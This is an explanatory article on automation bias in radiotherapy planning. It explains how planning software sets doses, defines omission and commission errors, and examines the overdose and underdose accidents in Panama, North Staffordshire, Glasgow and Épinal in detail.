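# Automation bias in radiotherapy planning: why clinicians accept wrong computer-calculated doses, and what catches them

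## How does a computer set a radiation dose, and what is automation bias?

Radiotherapy treats disease, usually cancer, with high-energy radiation. About half of all cancer patients need it at some stage, according to *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, a 2008 guide to preventing treatment errors by the Royal College of Radiologists and four other British bodies. In the most common form, a machine called a linear accelerator sends a beam of X-rays into the body from outside. Some machines use radioactive cobalt as the source instead. The dose has to be high enough to kill the tumour but low enough for the healthy tissue around it to recover, and the range between the two is narrow.

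Radiotherapy departments once worked out the machine settings by hand. Now software called a treatment planning system calculates the dose a patient will receive and the settings needed to deliver it, and people check the result. The result is nearly always right, but in several documented accidents it was badly wrong, and trained staff kept using it to treat patients for months.

### One patient, from scan to last treatment

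A patient at a British hospital has a tumour in the chest. A clinical oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, proposes radiotherapy, usually after a meeting with colleagues, and obtains the patient's consent. Radiographers take a CT scan with the patient in exactly the position he will be in for treatment, sometimes in a moulded support that keeps him still. Mould-room technologists make these supports and also custom shields, according to IPEM, the professional body for medical physicists in Britain.

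The oncologist then outlines the tumour on the scan, and the oncologist or a trained colleague outlines the organs that need protection. Each outline is called a contour. A margin around the target allows for movement and set-up error, and the enlarged shape is called the planning target volume (PTV). Clinicians differ considerably in where they draw contours, yet in 2008 a second clinician did not usually review them. Software now often draws the first version. The UK government's *Advancing safer radiotherapy*, the 2025 successor to the 2008 guide, warns that automatic and manual contours go wrong in different ways and that both need systematic peer review.

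The oncologist also prescribes the total dose, the number of sessions and the dose at each, and then a planner takes over. In Britain the planner is a physicist or a radiographer who specialises in planning (Cancer Research UK, *Who gives radiotherapy?*). In Australia radiation therapists largely do both the planning and the treating (Panettieri and Gagliardi, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of radiotherapy planning*). The planner chooses the beams, the planning system computes the dose they would leave in the body, and the planner adjusts the beams until the target gets enough and the organs don't get too much.

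Different people then check different parts of the plan. In the 2008 guide's example, the oncologist checks that the dose across the PTV stays between 95% and 107% of the prescription. The planner and the oncologist both check that the machine setting looks reasonable, but only the planner has to confirm that the calculation behind it is correct. English rules at the time also required a recalculation by a method independent of both the planning computer and the person who had made the plan. Local arrangements vary. The Edinburgh Cancer Centre's *Radiotherapy Planning* page lists checks by other technologists, by oncologists and by a second planning program. At Stanford, where the whole process takes about a week, the oncologist confirms the plan and passes it to a medical physicist, the specialist responsible for the accuracy of dose calculations and equipment.

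The approved settings travel over a network to a record-and-verify system, which loads them into the treatment machine at every session. Hospitals used to copy more of these settings by hand, which led to errors. At each visit two radiographers identify the patient, position him, confirm the settings and switch on the beam. They may take an image to check his position, or put a detector on his skin to measure the dose. A clinic reviews him during the weeks of treatment.

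The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes between a check, which confirms that a calculation is right, and a verification, which confirms that the recorded data match their source. Much of what happens after planning is verification, and a wrong number passes every verification as long as everyone copies it correctly.

### What the number on the machine means

The unit of absorbed dose is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue; 1 Gy is 100 centigray (cGy). Most patients receive their dose in smaller parts called fractions, usually one a day, because this does less damage to healthy tissue. A course may have as many as 36 fractions.

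Nobody can set a machine to "3 gray", though, because the dose at the tumour depends on how deep it lies and what the beam passes through on the way. A linear accelerator meters its output in monitor units. A cobalt machine, whose source gives off radiation all the time, runs for a set number of minutes or seconds. In either case the conversion is a division:

monitor units = dose wanted at a point ÷ dose that one monitor unit delivers at that point

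Only the second quantity is difficult to determine, because it changes with the beam's size, the depth, the distance from the source and anything in the beam's path.

The 2008 guide works through a simple case. The prescription is 30 Gy in 10 fractions to the middle of a chest 22 cm thick, from two beams facing each other, each 8.5 by 16 cm. The daily dose is therefore 3 Gy at a depth of 11 cm. The computer looks up how much a beam of that size weakens over that depth and returns 189 monitor units. The beam from below needs 192 because it passes through the couch. If each beam supplies half the dose, one monitor unit delivers about 0.8 cGy at the tumour. A colleague can then work backwards from the 189 units to the dose. In the guide's example, a difference of more than 2% means rechecking the data, and one of more than 5% triggers an alert.

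Suppose the first answer had been 378. It would have doubled the dose, and there is nothing odd about 378 as a number.

Devices placed in the beam complicate the dose calculation. A shielding block is a piece of metal that protects healthy tissue. A multileaf collimator does a similar job with rows of thin metal leaves that computer-controlled motors slide into place. A wedge, thick at one edge and thin at the other, makes the beam stronger on one side so that several beams can add up to an even dose. Because the wedge absorbs radiation, the planner raises the monitor units to compensate, so treating the patient without the wedge causes a large overdose. One British patient had 14 fractions without the planned wedge on one of two beams, because someone did not enter it when copying the plan from paper into the record-and-verify system. The guide gives the overdose as about 135%.

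### Why nobody sees it

The beam is invisible, and the patient doesn't feel it. Injury takes days or weeks to appear, and then looks like a stronger version of an expected side effect. At a hospital in Maryland, staff noticed reddened skin on several patients over the 13 months from September 1987 and sometimes mentioned it to the oncologist, who judged it normal. Those patients were receiving 75% more than their prescribed dose, according to *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, a set of accident summaries from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

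Clinical observation can do better than that. The Royal College of Radiologists cites an estimate that watching patients' reactions, such as those of the skin, can reveal a 10% difference in dose, and in some settings 5%. This works best when a whole series of patients gets too much radiation. It does not work for underdoses, because a patient who gets too little radiation has fewer side effects, and the tumour may come back later for what look like ordinary reasons.

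Experience with typical values also helps. For common treatments such as breast and prostate, the monitor units for most patients fall within a predictable range, and the guide advises departments to record these ranges. A planner who has seen hundreds of similar plans may well question a value of 378.

Newer techniques have weakened this safeguard. Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026), in *Parallel/Opposed*, describe planning as choosing a combination of beam energy, angle, field shape and fluence, which is the pattern of intensity across the beam. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy that pattern varies within each beam, and a single plan can contain thousands of leaf positions. There is also no single correct plan to compare it with. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, report a comparison between institutions in which planners with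 identical dose objectives produced plans of widely varying quality. For plans this complex, the 2008 guide calls manual checking impracticable and relies instead on independent computer systems and measurements on a dummy patient, so a department may end up relying on a second computer to check the first.

### Four routes to a wrong dose

"The computer got it wrong" covers several quite different failures.

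The error most people imagine is faulty software, which miscalculates the dose even when staff enter correct information. It is hard to say how common such faults are. The British figures in the 2008 guide mostly exclude them because hospitals reported equipment failures under separate regulations.

In other accidents, the software accepts bad input. In Panama in 2000, staff entered several shielding blocks as if they were one, and the planning system gave no warning and returned treatment times about twice as long as they should have been. It is debatable whether the input or the program was at fault, and the IAEA drew lessons for both the hospital and the manufacturer. Newer software can have the same problem. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a prototype that draws the contours and builds the plan automatically after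 a user fills in a form. The form limits each entry to a permitted range, but it accepted a 3 mm margin where the department's prostate protocol called for 4 mm at the back and 6 mm everywhere else. The finished plans met their dose targets for the undersized PTV, but when assessed on the correct PTV, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

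A program can also calculate correctly but use the wrong beam data. Planning software contains a description of the hospital's own machine, which staff must keep current. Cobalt decays, so an old source needs longer treatment times than a fresh one. When the Maryland hospital replaced its source in 1987, a physicist updated every file except the one for an accessory that the oncologist had said the department would no longer use. The department started using the accessory again about half a year later.

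Finally, people can misuse correct output. From 1982, staff at a British hospital adjusted the computer's results by hand for the distance between the source and the patient, although the program had already made that correction. For about nine years, patients received doses that were 5% to 35% too low.

These four differ enough that no single safeguard covers them all. A second program with its own data can expose a miscalculation, but if it reads the same outdated file, it will repeat the error. Checking the computer's output would have found nothing wrong at the British hospital because the mistake came afterwards, which is why the Royal College of Radiologists wants the check to cover the whole path from the prescription in gray to the delivered monitor units. A recalculation cannot reveal that the margin on the form was too small, since the dose matches what was written on the form.

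### Automation bias and its relatives

The psychological terms come largely from aviation. In *Automation*, a report on work done with NASA, Skitka explains that aids meant to remove human error can create new kinds of error, including omission and commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. The table shows how these and related terms apply to radiotherapy.

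| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Letting a computer's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | A physicist approves a treatment time because the planning system produced it, without estimating it first |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the computer did not flag it | No warning appears, so the planner overlooks a missing wedge |
| Commission error | Following wrong output despite available evidence against it | A hand calculation gives half the computer's figure, and staff treat with the computer's |
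| Complacency | Monitoring a system too little because it has seemed reliable | A radiographer with a full waiting room stops comparing the screen with the plan |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring output that is correct | A planner shortens a correct treatment time because the old software gave lower ones |

Complacency and automation bias overlap, but researchers had mostly studied them separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed them together. Complacency is mainly a problem of attention and sets in when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine, whereas a commission error can happen to someone who is paying full attention. Skitka distinguishes people who never look at the other evidence from people who look at it and discount it. A physicist who skips the hand calculation is in the first group. A physicist who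 does it, finds a discrepancy and concludes that the hand calculation must be wrong is in the second, and making hand calculations compulsory would not help much in that case.

How widely to apply the label is less settled. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. On a loose reading, that covers almost any accident in which staff used a wrong figure from a computer. The stricter definition in the table applies only when other evidence was available and staff relied on the computer's answer instead. A radiographer who delivers exactly what an approved plan specifies, with no sign that anything is wrong, has made no error of judgement. The British hospital case doesn't fit under-reliance neatly either, because the staff misunderstood what the computer had done rather than distrusting it.

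In all of the accidents, people saw a wrong number that they could, in principle, have questioned. A second calculation, a detector reading, or a patient asking why the machine ran longer that day can make someone doubt such a number.

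## What happened in Panama when planning software doubled the dose?

The planning software in Panama calculated treatment times that were too long. In one typical case, the time was about 1.3 minutes for each beam instead of about 0.7. From August 2000 to March 2001, the Instituto Oncológico Nacional in Panama City, the country's only public radiotherapy centre, treated 28 patients using these wrong times. The government then called in foreign doctors and physicists, who published their findings as the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). Cari Borrás, the lead medical physicist at the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), joined them there. Borrás's later paper, *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006), corrects some of the early figures and follows the patients to August 2005.

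### One machine, two hospitals

The institute gave radiotherapy to about 1,100 people in 2000. Its single cobalt machine ran from six in the morning to nine at night and treated 70 to 80 patients a day. Two physicists and an assistant did the planning. The rules required an oncologist to be present during treatment, but in the evenings there was often only a technologist.

In 1999 most of the institute moved to a former US Army hospital elsewhere in the city. The treatment room there did not meet Panama's shielding rules, so the cobalt machine stayed at the old site, along with the physics charts that recorded treatment times. The clinical charts were at the new site, where an oncologist saw each patient halfway through the course and again at the end. This was usually not the oncologist who had written the prescription. The physics charts were kept elsewhere, so a doctor who heard about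 a patient's diarrhoea did not have the treatment time to hand.

### The fifth block

Pelvic treatments usually involved four beams, from the front, the back and each side. According to Borrás, four of the five oncologists treated the pelvis without shielding blocks. The fifth required at least four blocks in the front and back beams, one in each corner, to protect part of the small bowel and the tops of the thigh bones. Some women who had undergone a hysterectomy also needed a block in the middle, over the scar.

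The institute had used its planning system, the RTP/2 made by Multidata Systems International of St. Louis, since 1993. One of the system's calculations gave the treatment time for a dose at a single point and accepted more than four blocks. Another, labelled External Beam, also mapped the dose across the body but accepted at most four blocks per beam. One oncologist wanted dose maps for patients with five blocks. The 2001 investigators could not date that request exactly, but a later IAEA summary dates it to April 2000.

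At first the physicists entered only the four largest of the five blocks used in treatment. The program therefore counted scattered radiation from tissue that the omitted block shielded, and patients got a few per cent less than their prescribed dose. The physicists understood this and accepted it for the time being. The workaround was fairly safe, but they found it technically unsatisfactory and replaced it with a dangerous one in August 2000.

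To enter a block, a planner traces its outline on a digitizing tablet, which sends the coordinates to the computer. The physicists had done this one block at a time, but they now discovered that they could trace several blocks together and enter them as one. Together, the blocks were like a cardboard frame around the unshielded part of the beam. The planner traced one loop around the frame's opening, then a second around its outside edge.

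This was also quicker, so staff started using it for patients with four blocks, who had never needed it. Only three of the 28 overexposed patients had five blocks, according to Borrás. Nobody wrote the new method down, tested it or asked Multidata about it.

### Two loops in the same direction

Without a written procedure, the physicists did not always trace the loops the same way. The calculated treatment time was nearly right when they traced the inner loop clockwise and the outer loop anticlockwise, but about double when they traced both clockwise. PAHO's physicists found 56 patients whose blocks had been entered as a single outline. By chance, the loops ran in the same direction for 28 of them, who received 65% too much radiation on average, with individual errors from 10% to 105%. The other 28 received about 6% too much.

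Multidata explained the difference in an August 2001 letter to customers, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2001) passed on to American hospitals. The program could handle any outline that did not cross itself. Two loops in opposite directions can make such an outline, like a letter C whose ends touch. Two loops in the same direction make a spiral, which has to cross itself to get back to its starting point. The company said this shape was "not a true polygon" and could raise the calculated time by 50 to 500%.

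How the program handled a crossed outline is less clear. Consultants from the MD Anderson hospital in Houston reproduced the error in April 2001 and suspected that the program was leaving out scattered radiation, but they could not fully explain it. The IAEA's team tested the program using a beam 15 cm square with a block in each corner, each letting through 5% of the radiation. When the team entered the blocks separately, the calculated dose along the centre of the beam hardly changed, as expected with the middle uncovered. When they entered the same blocks as two loops in the same direction, the calculated dose 10 cm deep fell by half.

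The team then tried a single small block in one corner and got much the same wrong result, so neither the number nor the size of the blocks mattered. The calculated dose did change with the transmission figure, the percentage of radiation that the blocks were meant to let through. This suggests the program was also reducing the calculated dose from the open part of the beam. Because it calculated half as much dose per minute, it doubled the treatment time, although the real beam was as strong as before.

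The software gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places whichever way the loops ran, but the dose map did change. Borrás compares two maps of the same rectal treatment, with times of 1.01 and 0.50 minutes, and thinks the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed the odd shape of the curves. The IAEA's team was more forgiving, because the differences are harder to see when several beams overlap. Multidata pointed out that a crossed outline also produced a solid line between two block symbols in one view, but this was a poor warning because some correctly entered blocks produced the same line.

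### A hand calculation for one patient

Anyone with the patient's chart and the machine's data tables could have found the error with a calculator. The investigators did this for all 28 patients, using one formula for each beam:

dose = dose rate × field-size factor × depth factor × tray factor × time

Patient 22 was an older woman with cervical cancer who had her treatment in January and February 2001. Her figures were:

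| Beam | Dose rate (Gy/min) | Field-size factor | Depth factor | Tray factor | Time (min) | Dose (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.982 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Back | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.982 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Right side | 1.75 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.982 | 1.33 | 0.70 |
| Left side | 1.75 | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.982 | 1.33 | 0.70 |
| Total per session | | | | | | 3.82 |

The dose rate is what a standard beam 10 cm square delivers half a centimetre below the surface, where the dose is highest. It was 1.85 Gy per minute in August 2000 and had fallen to 1.75 by January as the cobalt decayed. The field-size factor is above 1 because a larger beam scatters more radiation towards the middle. The depth factor is the share of the dose that remains at the tumour, which is 12 cm deep from the front and 18.5 cm from the side. The tray that holds the blocks absorbs a little of the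 radiation, so its factor is 0.982. A beam with a wedge would need one more factor, about 0.72 for the wedge the institute often used.

The institute's oncologists prescribed 1.8 to 2 Gy per session, but patient 22 was getting 3.82 Gy. The front beam ran for 1.32 minutes, or 79 seconds. Scaling that time down to a 2 Gy dose gives 1.32 × 2 ÷ 3.82 = 0.69 minutes, or about 41 seconds.

Other patients' charts supported the same conclusion. The IAEA's team reviewed ten people treated for prostate or cervical cancer in the same period whose plans did not use the shortcut. The three with cervical cancer had treatment times of 0.5 to 0.8 minutes per beam. One of them had four blocks, like most of the overexposed patients, and her times were 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 minutes.

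An even quicker test was to compare the treatment times with and without the blocks. Corner blocks do not cover the middle of the beam, so they should change the time for a dose there by only a few per cent. Even going from a 5 cm square to a 20 cm square changed this machine's output by only about 13%. Multidata's August letter, sent five months after the last of these treatments, told customers to investigate whenever shaping the beam changed the time by more than roughly that amount.

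### Why 61 Gy can do the damage of 83

Patient 22 had 16 sessions before dehydration and diarrhoea forced her doctors to stop. She had received 61.18 Gy in total. The institute usually prescribed around 50 Gy for cervical cancer, with an extra 10 to 20 Gy for some patients. Comparing the totals understates the harm, because each of her sessions delivered nearly twice the normal dose, and larger doses per session do more harm for the same total.

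The standard model of radiation damage has two parts. One grows in proportion to the dose in a session, *d*, and the other with its square. The ratio between their strengths, called alpha/beta, is the session dose at which both parts do equal damage. Tissues with a low ratio are more sensitive to the size of each session. The total effect of a dose *D* is then proportional to

D × (1 + d ÷ alpha/beta)

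To compare two schedules, one sets their effects equal. The dose in 2 Gy sessions that would do the same damage comes out as

equivalent dose = D × (d + alpha/beta) ÷ (2 + alpha/beta)

For late damage to the intestine, the investigators used a ratio of 3 Gy. For patient 22, that gives 61.18 × (3.82 + 3) ÷ (2 + 3), or about 83 Gy. Sixteen correct sessions of 2 Gy would have given her 32 Gy, so her physical dose was 1.9 times what it should have been by then, and the expected late damage corresponded to 2.6 times the correct dose. For comparison, 65 Gy to a sizeable area of bowel causes ulcers and other serious injury in a quarter to a half of patients within five years.

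The figure has limited use for patient 22, who died about seven weeks after her last session. It assumes an alpha/beta ratio of 3, which applies to damage that appears months or years later, and the IAEA's team warned against using these results for early reactions. Borrás also calculates rectal doses with a ratio of 10, which would put her equivalent dose at about 70 Gy.

### Four months of looking in the wrong place

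Two physicists checked and signed every chart at the institute. They confirmed that the prescription and the computer's results had been copied correctly, which the Royal College of Radiologists would call a verification, but neither recalculated the treatment time. The technologists saw the times at every session but had no part in calculating the dose, and they apparently did not notice that some patients were under the beam for twice as long as others with similar diseases. Only about one in 17 of the patients treated over the seven months were affected.

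In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review the plans. This review was the best chance to stop the accident, but the physicists found nothing wrong in the charts because they didn't check the computer's treatment times and dose maps. The IAEA's team concluded that staff had implicitly assumed that the computer was right, though it is harder to say whether automation bias explains the accident. More patients had the same symptoms in December, but treatment continued. Eight of the 28 started treatment in December or later.

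The physicists began another search in February and found the fault in March. They confirmed it by measuring the dose in a water phantom, a tank of water that stands in for the patient. On 24 March the health ministry asked PAHO for help and sent the records of a patient who had died. PAHO's physicists calculated by hand that he had received about 94 Gy. Borrás gives the patient's prescribed dose as 40 Gy.

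One patient continued to be overdosed at a second hospital. He had bowel trouble after six sessions at the institute and moved to a private centre, where one of the institute's physicists also worked. The physicist set the new treatment time by scaling the old one by the relative strengths of the two cobalt machines. The scaling was correct, but the old time was already wrong. The 2001 investigators, who had no records from the second hospital, estimated his dose at the institute at 19 Gy and expected no catastrophic harm. PAHO later established that he had received 93 Gy in total, against a prescription of 65 Gy.

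### Why two audits passed the system

Outside experts tested the planning system in February 1999 and again in February 2001. In 1999 the IAEA's auditors recalculated the treatment times on some randomly chosen charts, and their results were within 1% of the computer's. They also had the program plan a dose to a point in a water phantom, ran the beam for the calculated time and measured the dose at that point, which was within 1.8% of the planned dose. Their test beams included one with two blocks.

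By the second audit, the shortcut had been in use for six months and several of the patients were dead. The auditors again compared planned with measured doses, this time for open beams, a beam with a wedge and a beam with one block, and found differences of no more than 2.1%. Those results were correct, because the program worked properly when someone entered the blocks in the ordinary way. Nobody told the auditors that staff had changed the method, and the department had no written procedures that might have shown it.

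The IAEA's account of the 2001 audit does not mention a hand check of patients' charts like the one in 1999. Such a check might have exposed the problem, but with one patient in 17 affected, a random sample of ten charts would have missed all the affected patients slightly more than half the time.

A postal check could not have caught the error either. The institute regularly irradiated small detectors and sent them away for reading, and its result in August 2000 was 4% out, within the 5% limit. This tested only the cobalt unit and an ordinary time calculation. In effect, the institute had good quality control for the unit but none for the computer that calculated treatment times.

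The department had applied to Panama's regulator for authorization in 1997 and still did not have it when the accident happened. The regulator had repeatedly asked for manuals on radiation protection and quality assurance, and in October 2000 it began disciplinary action because the institute had not complied with its instructions. It learned of the accident only on 14 May 2001, about two months after the institute's director did.

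### What happened to the patients

Eight of the 28 had died by the time the investigators arrived at the end of May 2001. The team judged that radiation had caused or probably caused five of the deaths and that cancer had caused one. It had too little information to judge the other two. The survivors' injuries were mostly in the bowel and included persistent bloody diarrhoea, ulcers and dead tissue. The team expected about three quarters of the survivors to develop serious complications.

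Borrás's later figures show more deaths. Seventeen patients had died by May 2002, 13 of them from rectal complications. By August 2005, 23 had died, at least 18 of them from radiation. Patients who died in the first few months typically had severe intestinal injury followed by infection, while those who died later had blockages, dead tissue or perforations. One woman gradually lost the use of her legs because the radiation had damaged nerves in her lower back, and she had died by November 2004. All five survivors had bowel problems.

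The follow-up also found that, among the 125 pelvic patients outside the overexposed group, more cervical cancers had come back than the doctors expected. Borrás suspects the cause was the long gaps between external treatment and brachytherapy, in which doctors place radioactive sources inside the body. The hospital had only four shielded rooms for this, which other patients also used. Nobody had been looking for undertreatment, which might well have gone unnoticed without the overdoses.

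### The manual, the manufacturer and the courts

Multidata's manual described the product as a decision support system, stated that "it is the responsibility of the user to validate any RESULTS", and told users to verify results by independent means. The institute did not do this. A hand calculation for the first patient would have revealed the doubled treatment time.

The manual was much less helpful about blocks. It gave the limit of four but did not explain how to trace them. A separate section on the program's mathematics mentioned that each block counted as its own outline. It also stated that it did not matter whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, which is true of a simple outline but could easily have reassured someone drawing two loops. Borrás calls the shortcut a violation of the instructions, while the IAEA's team doubted that the instructions were clear enough. The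 team has the better case on tracing, but the limit of four was unambiguous.

Multidata first blamed the users. In a press release on 14 June 2001, it warned against trying to "fool" the system and said it could not reproduce the error with its current software (Multidata, 2001). Eight weeks later, the company announced that the program did accept improper outlines and said it was testing a filter to reject them.

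The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the software in 1997. According to Borrás, FDA inspectors found that Multidata had already received at least six complaints about calculation errors with certain block shapes, and that the newest version could still make the same mistake. The company had not traced the cause in its code when customers reported the problem. In a public statement, the FDA named three contributing factors: the hospital's failure to verify plans, the way staff entered the blocks and the way the software interpreted them.

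American hospitals had already had smaller accidents of this kind. NRC staff searched a database of treatment errors going back to 1990 for *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001). Most of the errors involving planning systems or computer-driven devices came from wrong data entry, but some came from the programs themselves. In one case, pressing the enter key twice doubled a step setting. The notice asked hospitals to review their procedures but imposed no new requirements.

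The IAEA team's recommendations would have cost the institute little. The team wanted departments to treat the planning system as safety equipment, like the cobalt machine, and to recalculate by hand the treatment time and the dose at one point. It said staff should test and document any change of method before using it on patients, and ask the manufacturer first if the manual does not cover it. When patients react badly, staff should recalculate and measure the dose. The team also recommended detectors on patients' bodies as an extra defence, but admitted that some countries would struggle to provide the training. However well second calculations and measurements perform elsewhere, an error of nearly 100% is about as easy to detect as any.

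The team said that pressure makes people work more mechanically and overlook signs of trouble, but it did not accept the workload as an excuse. It wanted the oncologist, physicist and technologist to discuss each new patient together. It advised manufacturers to make software as foolproof as possible and to show an on-screen warning when a user departs from the instructions.

In May 2003 the FDA stopped Multidata from making and distributing its devices through a consent decree, a court order the company agreed to. The trade magazine MD+DI reported that the company's manufacturing problems went back many years. In 2016 the FDA told hospitals to stop using Multidata's devices because the company had broken the decree by repairing water phantoms and exchanging them for newer models (24x7, 2016).

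Prosecutors charged three of the institute's physicists and sought convictions for second-degree murder. They did not charge the institute or any of the oncologists. In November 2004 the court acquitted one physicist, gave each of the others a four-year prison sentence, and banned them from their profession for seven years. The magazine Baseline reported the offence as involuntary manslaughter of 12 patients. Both convicted physicists appealed.

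Patients and families also sued Multidata, in Missouri and in Panama. The Missouri court dismissed the case because it belonged in Panama. The Panamanian court dismissed it because the plaintiffs had filed in both places at once. When Borrás wrote in 2006, the plaintiffs were free to sue again in Panama.

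## In what other cases did wrong planned doses reach patients?

The physicists in Panama gave their program an outline it could not handle. In most of the other well-documented accidents, the planning software calculated correctly. The errors came from what staff entered, how they used the result, or how it was transferred to the treatment machine.

### Correct figures that staff corrected again

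The British hospital whose staff adjusted the computer's output for nine years was in North Staffordshire. Before 1982 its technologists planned treatments by hand, usually with the patient's skin 100 cm from the source. For other distances they applied a correction factor, following an unwritten procedure. A planning system introduced in autumn 1982 made isocentric treatments much easier to plan. In these treatments the machine turns around a fixed point inside the tumour, so the skin is closer than 100 cm and the beam reaching it is stronger. The program already allowed for this, but when the first isocentric plan was ready, the technologists assumed it still needed their correction factor, and a physicist agreed.

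The size of the error follows from the inverse-square law, under which radiation falls to a quarter when the distance from the source doubles. If the machine turns around a tumour that is 100 cm from the source and 10 cm deep, the skin is 90 cm from the source, and the correction cuts the treatment to roughly (90 ÷ 100)², or 81%, of the standard figure. Applying the correction twice therefore gives the patient 81% of the prescribed dose. The shortfall would be about 6% at a depth of 3 cm and about 34% at 19 cm, close to the 5% to 35% that the IAEA reports.

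The treatment times staff saw were therefore a bit short, but they expected short times with this technique. The department had not fully tested the program before using it, and nobody independently recalculated individual patients' times. A colleague's check might not have caught the error, since anyone trained in the local custom would have applied the same factor. The error surfaced in 1991, when the hospital installed another planning system and its plans disagreed with the old ones.

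According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, the health authority appointed two outside doctors to review every case. The IAEA puts the total at 1,045 patients, 492 of whom had a local recurrence that the underdose could have caused, though some of those tumours would presumably have come back at the full dose. Public Health England's *Safer radiotherapy* gives the same number of patients but puts the underdose at 5% to 30%, and the Royal College of Radiologists, describing what appears to be the same accident, gives 1,094 patients and doses 20% to 30% too low. Only 6% of the department's patients had isocentric treatment, and for many of them it was only part of the course, which helps explain why nobody noticed a pattern.

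In Glasgow, staff also repeated a step that the computer had already done, and this time it raised the dose. In *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies*, a review of accidents for the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), Ortiz, Cosset and colleagues (2009) trace the error to two procedures that were in use at the same time. Under the old one, the planning system calculated the monitor units for 1 Gy, and someone multiplied the result by the daily dose. In May 2005 the Beatson Oncology Centre upgraded its record-and-verify system to take settings directly from the planning computer. For treatments that used this link, the planner now had the planning system calculate the units for the whole daily dose. A few techniques still used paper, including treatment of the whole brain and spine, which the centre did about six times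 a year.

Lisa Norris, who was 15, had this treatment for a rare brain tumour between 5 and 31 January 2006, according to the Scottish Executive's inquiry report, *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006). She was prescribed 35 Gy in 20 sessions, or 1.75 Gy a day, followed by a further 19.8 Gy to the tumour. A junior planner used the program to calculate the units for 1.75 Gy. The result was correct, and the planner copied it onto the old form. A colleague mistook it for the units for 1 Gy and multiplied it by 1.75.

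That mistake alone would have made the dose to the head 75% too high. The planner had also entered the wrong number of sessions, which happened to reduce the excess to 67%, so the patient received 2.92 Gy a day. Nineteen sessions at that dose total 55.5 Gy, 58% more than the 35 Gy meant for the full course. Most accounts give the 58% figure.

Someone who planned these treatments every week would probably have noticed that the number on the form was too high. A Science 2.0 blog post, *Glasgow radiotherapy accident, 2006*, gives it as 91 units per gray, when it should have been 54. The post is a weak source, but the two figures fit the known overdose. If each of the two side beams supplied half the dose, 54 units per gray means about 0.93 cGy per unit at the middle of the head, and 91 means about 0.55. The British guide's example of a 22 cm chest works out at about 0.8 cGy per unit, and the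 figure for a head should be higher because a head is thinner.

Hardly anyone in the department made plans this complex every week. The department graded its planners and plans on five levels, and its rules did not allow a junior planner to take on such a plan. The planner's supervisor seems mostly to have waited for questions, and the planner asked none. A more senior planner then checked the calculation and missed the error. BBC News' *Radiation report identifies error* (2006) quotes the government's inspector, Arthur Johnston, as saying that the centre had changed its way of working "without adequate analysis of the possible consequences for patient safety". Johnston assigned most of the responsibility to the principal planner. According to Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* (2006), the inquiry also criticised out-of-date training records and written procedures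 that no longer matched practice. There were also too few planning staff, with radiotherapy physics in Scotland at less than 60% of the recommended numbers.

Staff discovered the error after the nineteenth session, when the same planner repeated it for another patient and the colleague checking that plan caught it. The same kind of check had missed the error in the first patient's plan. *Accident prevention in radiotherapy* (Holmberg, 2007) suggests that a truly independent calculation might have prevented the overdose.

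The overdose caused serious burns. Lisa Norris died in October 2006, after the tumour had returned. Her father was convinced that the overdoses had killed her, but no inquiry established that. Ten years later, STV News' *Cancer patient given double the radiation dose required* reported that the overdose "was not found to be the cause of her death". Johnston wrote in the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016), an inquiry into a later overdose in Edinburgh, that she had died of the tumour.

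### The wrong wedge in Épinal

In 2004 the hospital in Épinal, in eastern France, switched from metal wedges to dynamic wedges for treating prostate cancer. With a dynamic wedge, one jaw of the machine slides across the field while the beam is on, so that one side gets more exposure than the other, as it would with a metal wedge.

The planning software could handle both metal and dynamic wedges, but its screens and manuals were in English. To choose a dynamic wedge, the operator had to tick a box marked "EW", for enhanced dynamic wedge, which showed no angle. The same screen listed the metal wedges with their angles, and some operators picked those, thinking they had chosen the new dynamic technique. The program correctly calculated the monitor units for a metal wedge. Staff then copied the numbers to the treatment machine by hand and selected the dynamic wedge there.

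A metal wedge on that machine always sat centred in the beam and was wide enough for the largest field, so even a narrow beam had to pass through its thick middle. A dynamic wedge starts from the edge of whatever field is in use, and so takes away much less from a small one. Ortiz and colleagues give the ratio between the two for a 45-degree wedge, a 6-megavolt beam and a depth of 15 cm:

| Field | Units for metal wedge ÷ units for dynamic wedge |
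|---|---|
| 5 × 5 cm | 1.83 |
| 10 × 10 cm | 1.55 |
| 15 × 15 cm | 1.32 |
| 20 × 20 cm | 1.12 |

A 10 cm square beam with the wrong kind of wedge would therefore deliver a dose 55% too high. The monitor units looked familiar to the staff because the old technique had always produced the same figures. The warning sign was that the figures had not gone down, but only someone who understood the new wedges would have expected them to.

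Until then, the hospital had protected patients with an independent calculation of the monitor units and with skin detectors called diodes. It dropped both checks for the new technique because its checking software could not handle dynamic wedges and the diode readings would have been much harder to interpret. Two of the planners had received two brief demonstrations of the software. The hospital's only physicist was also on call at another site.

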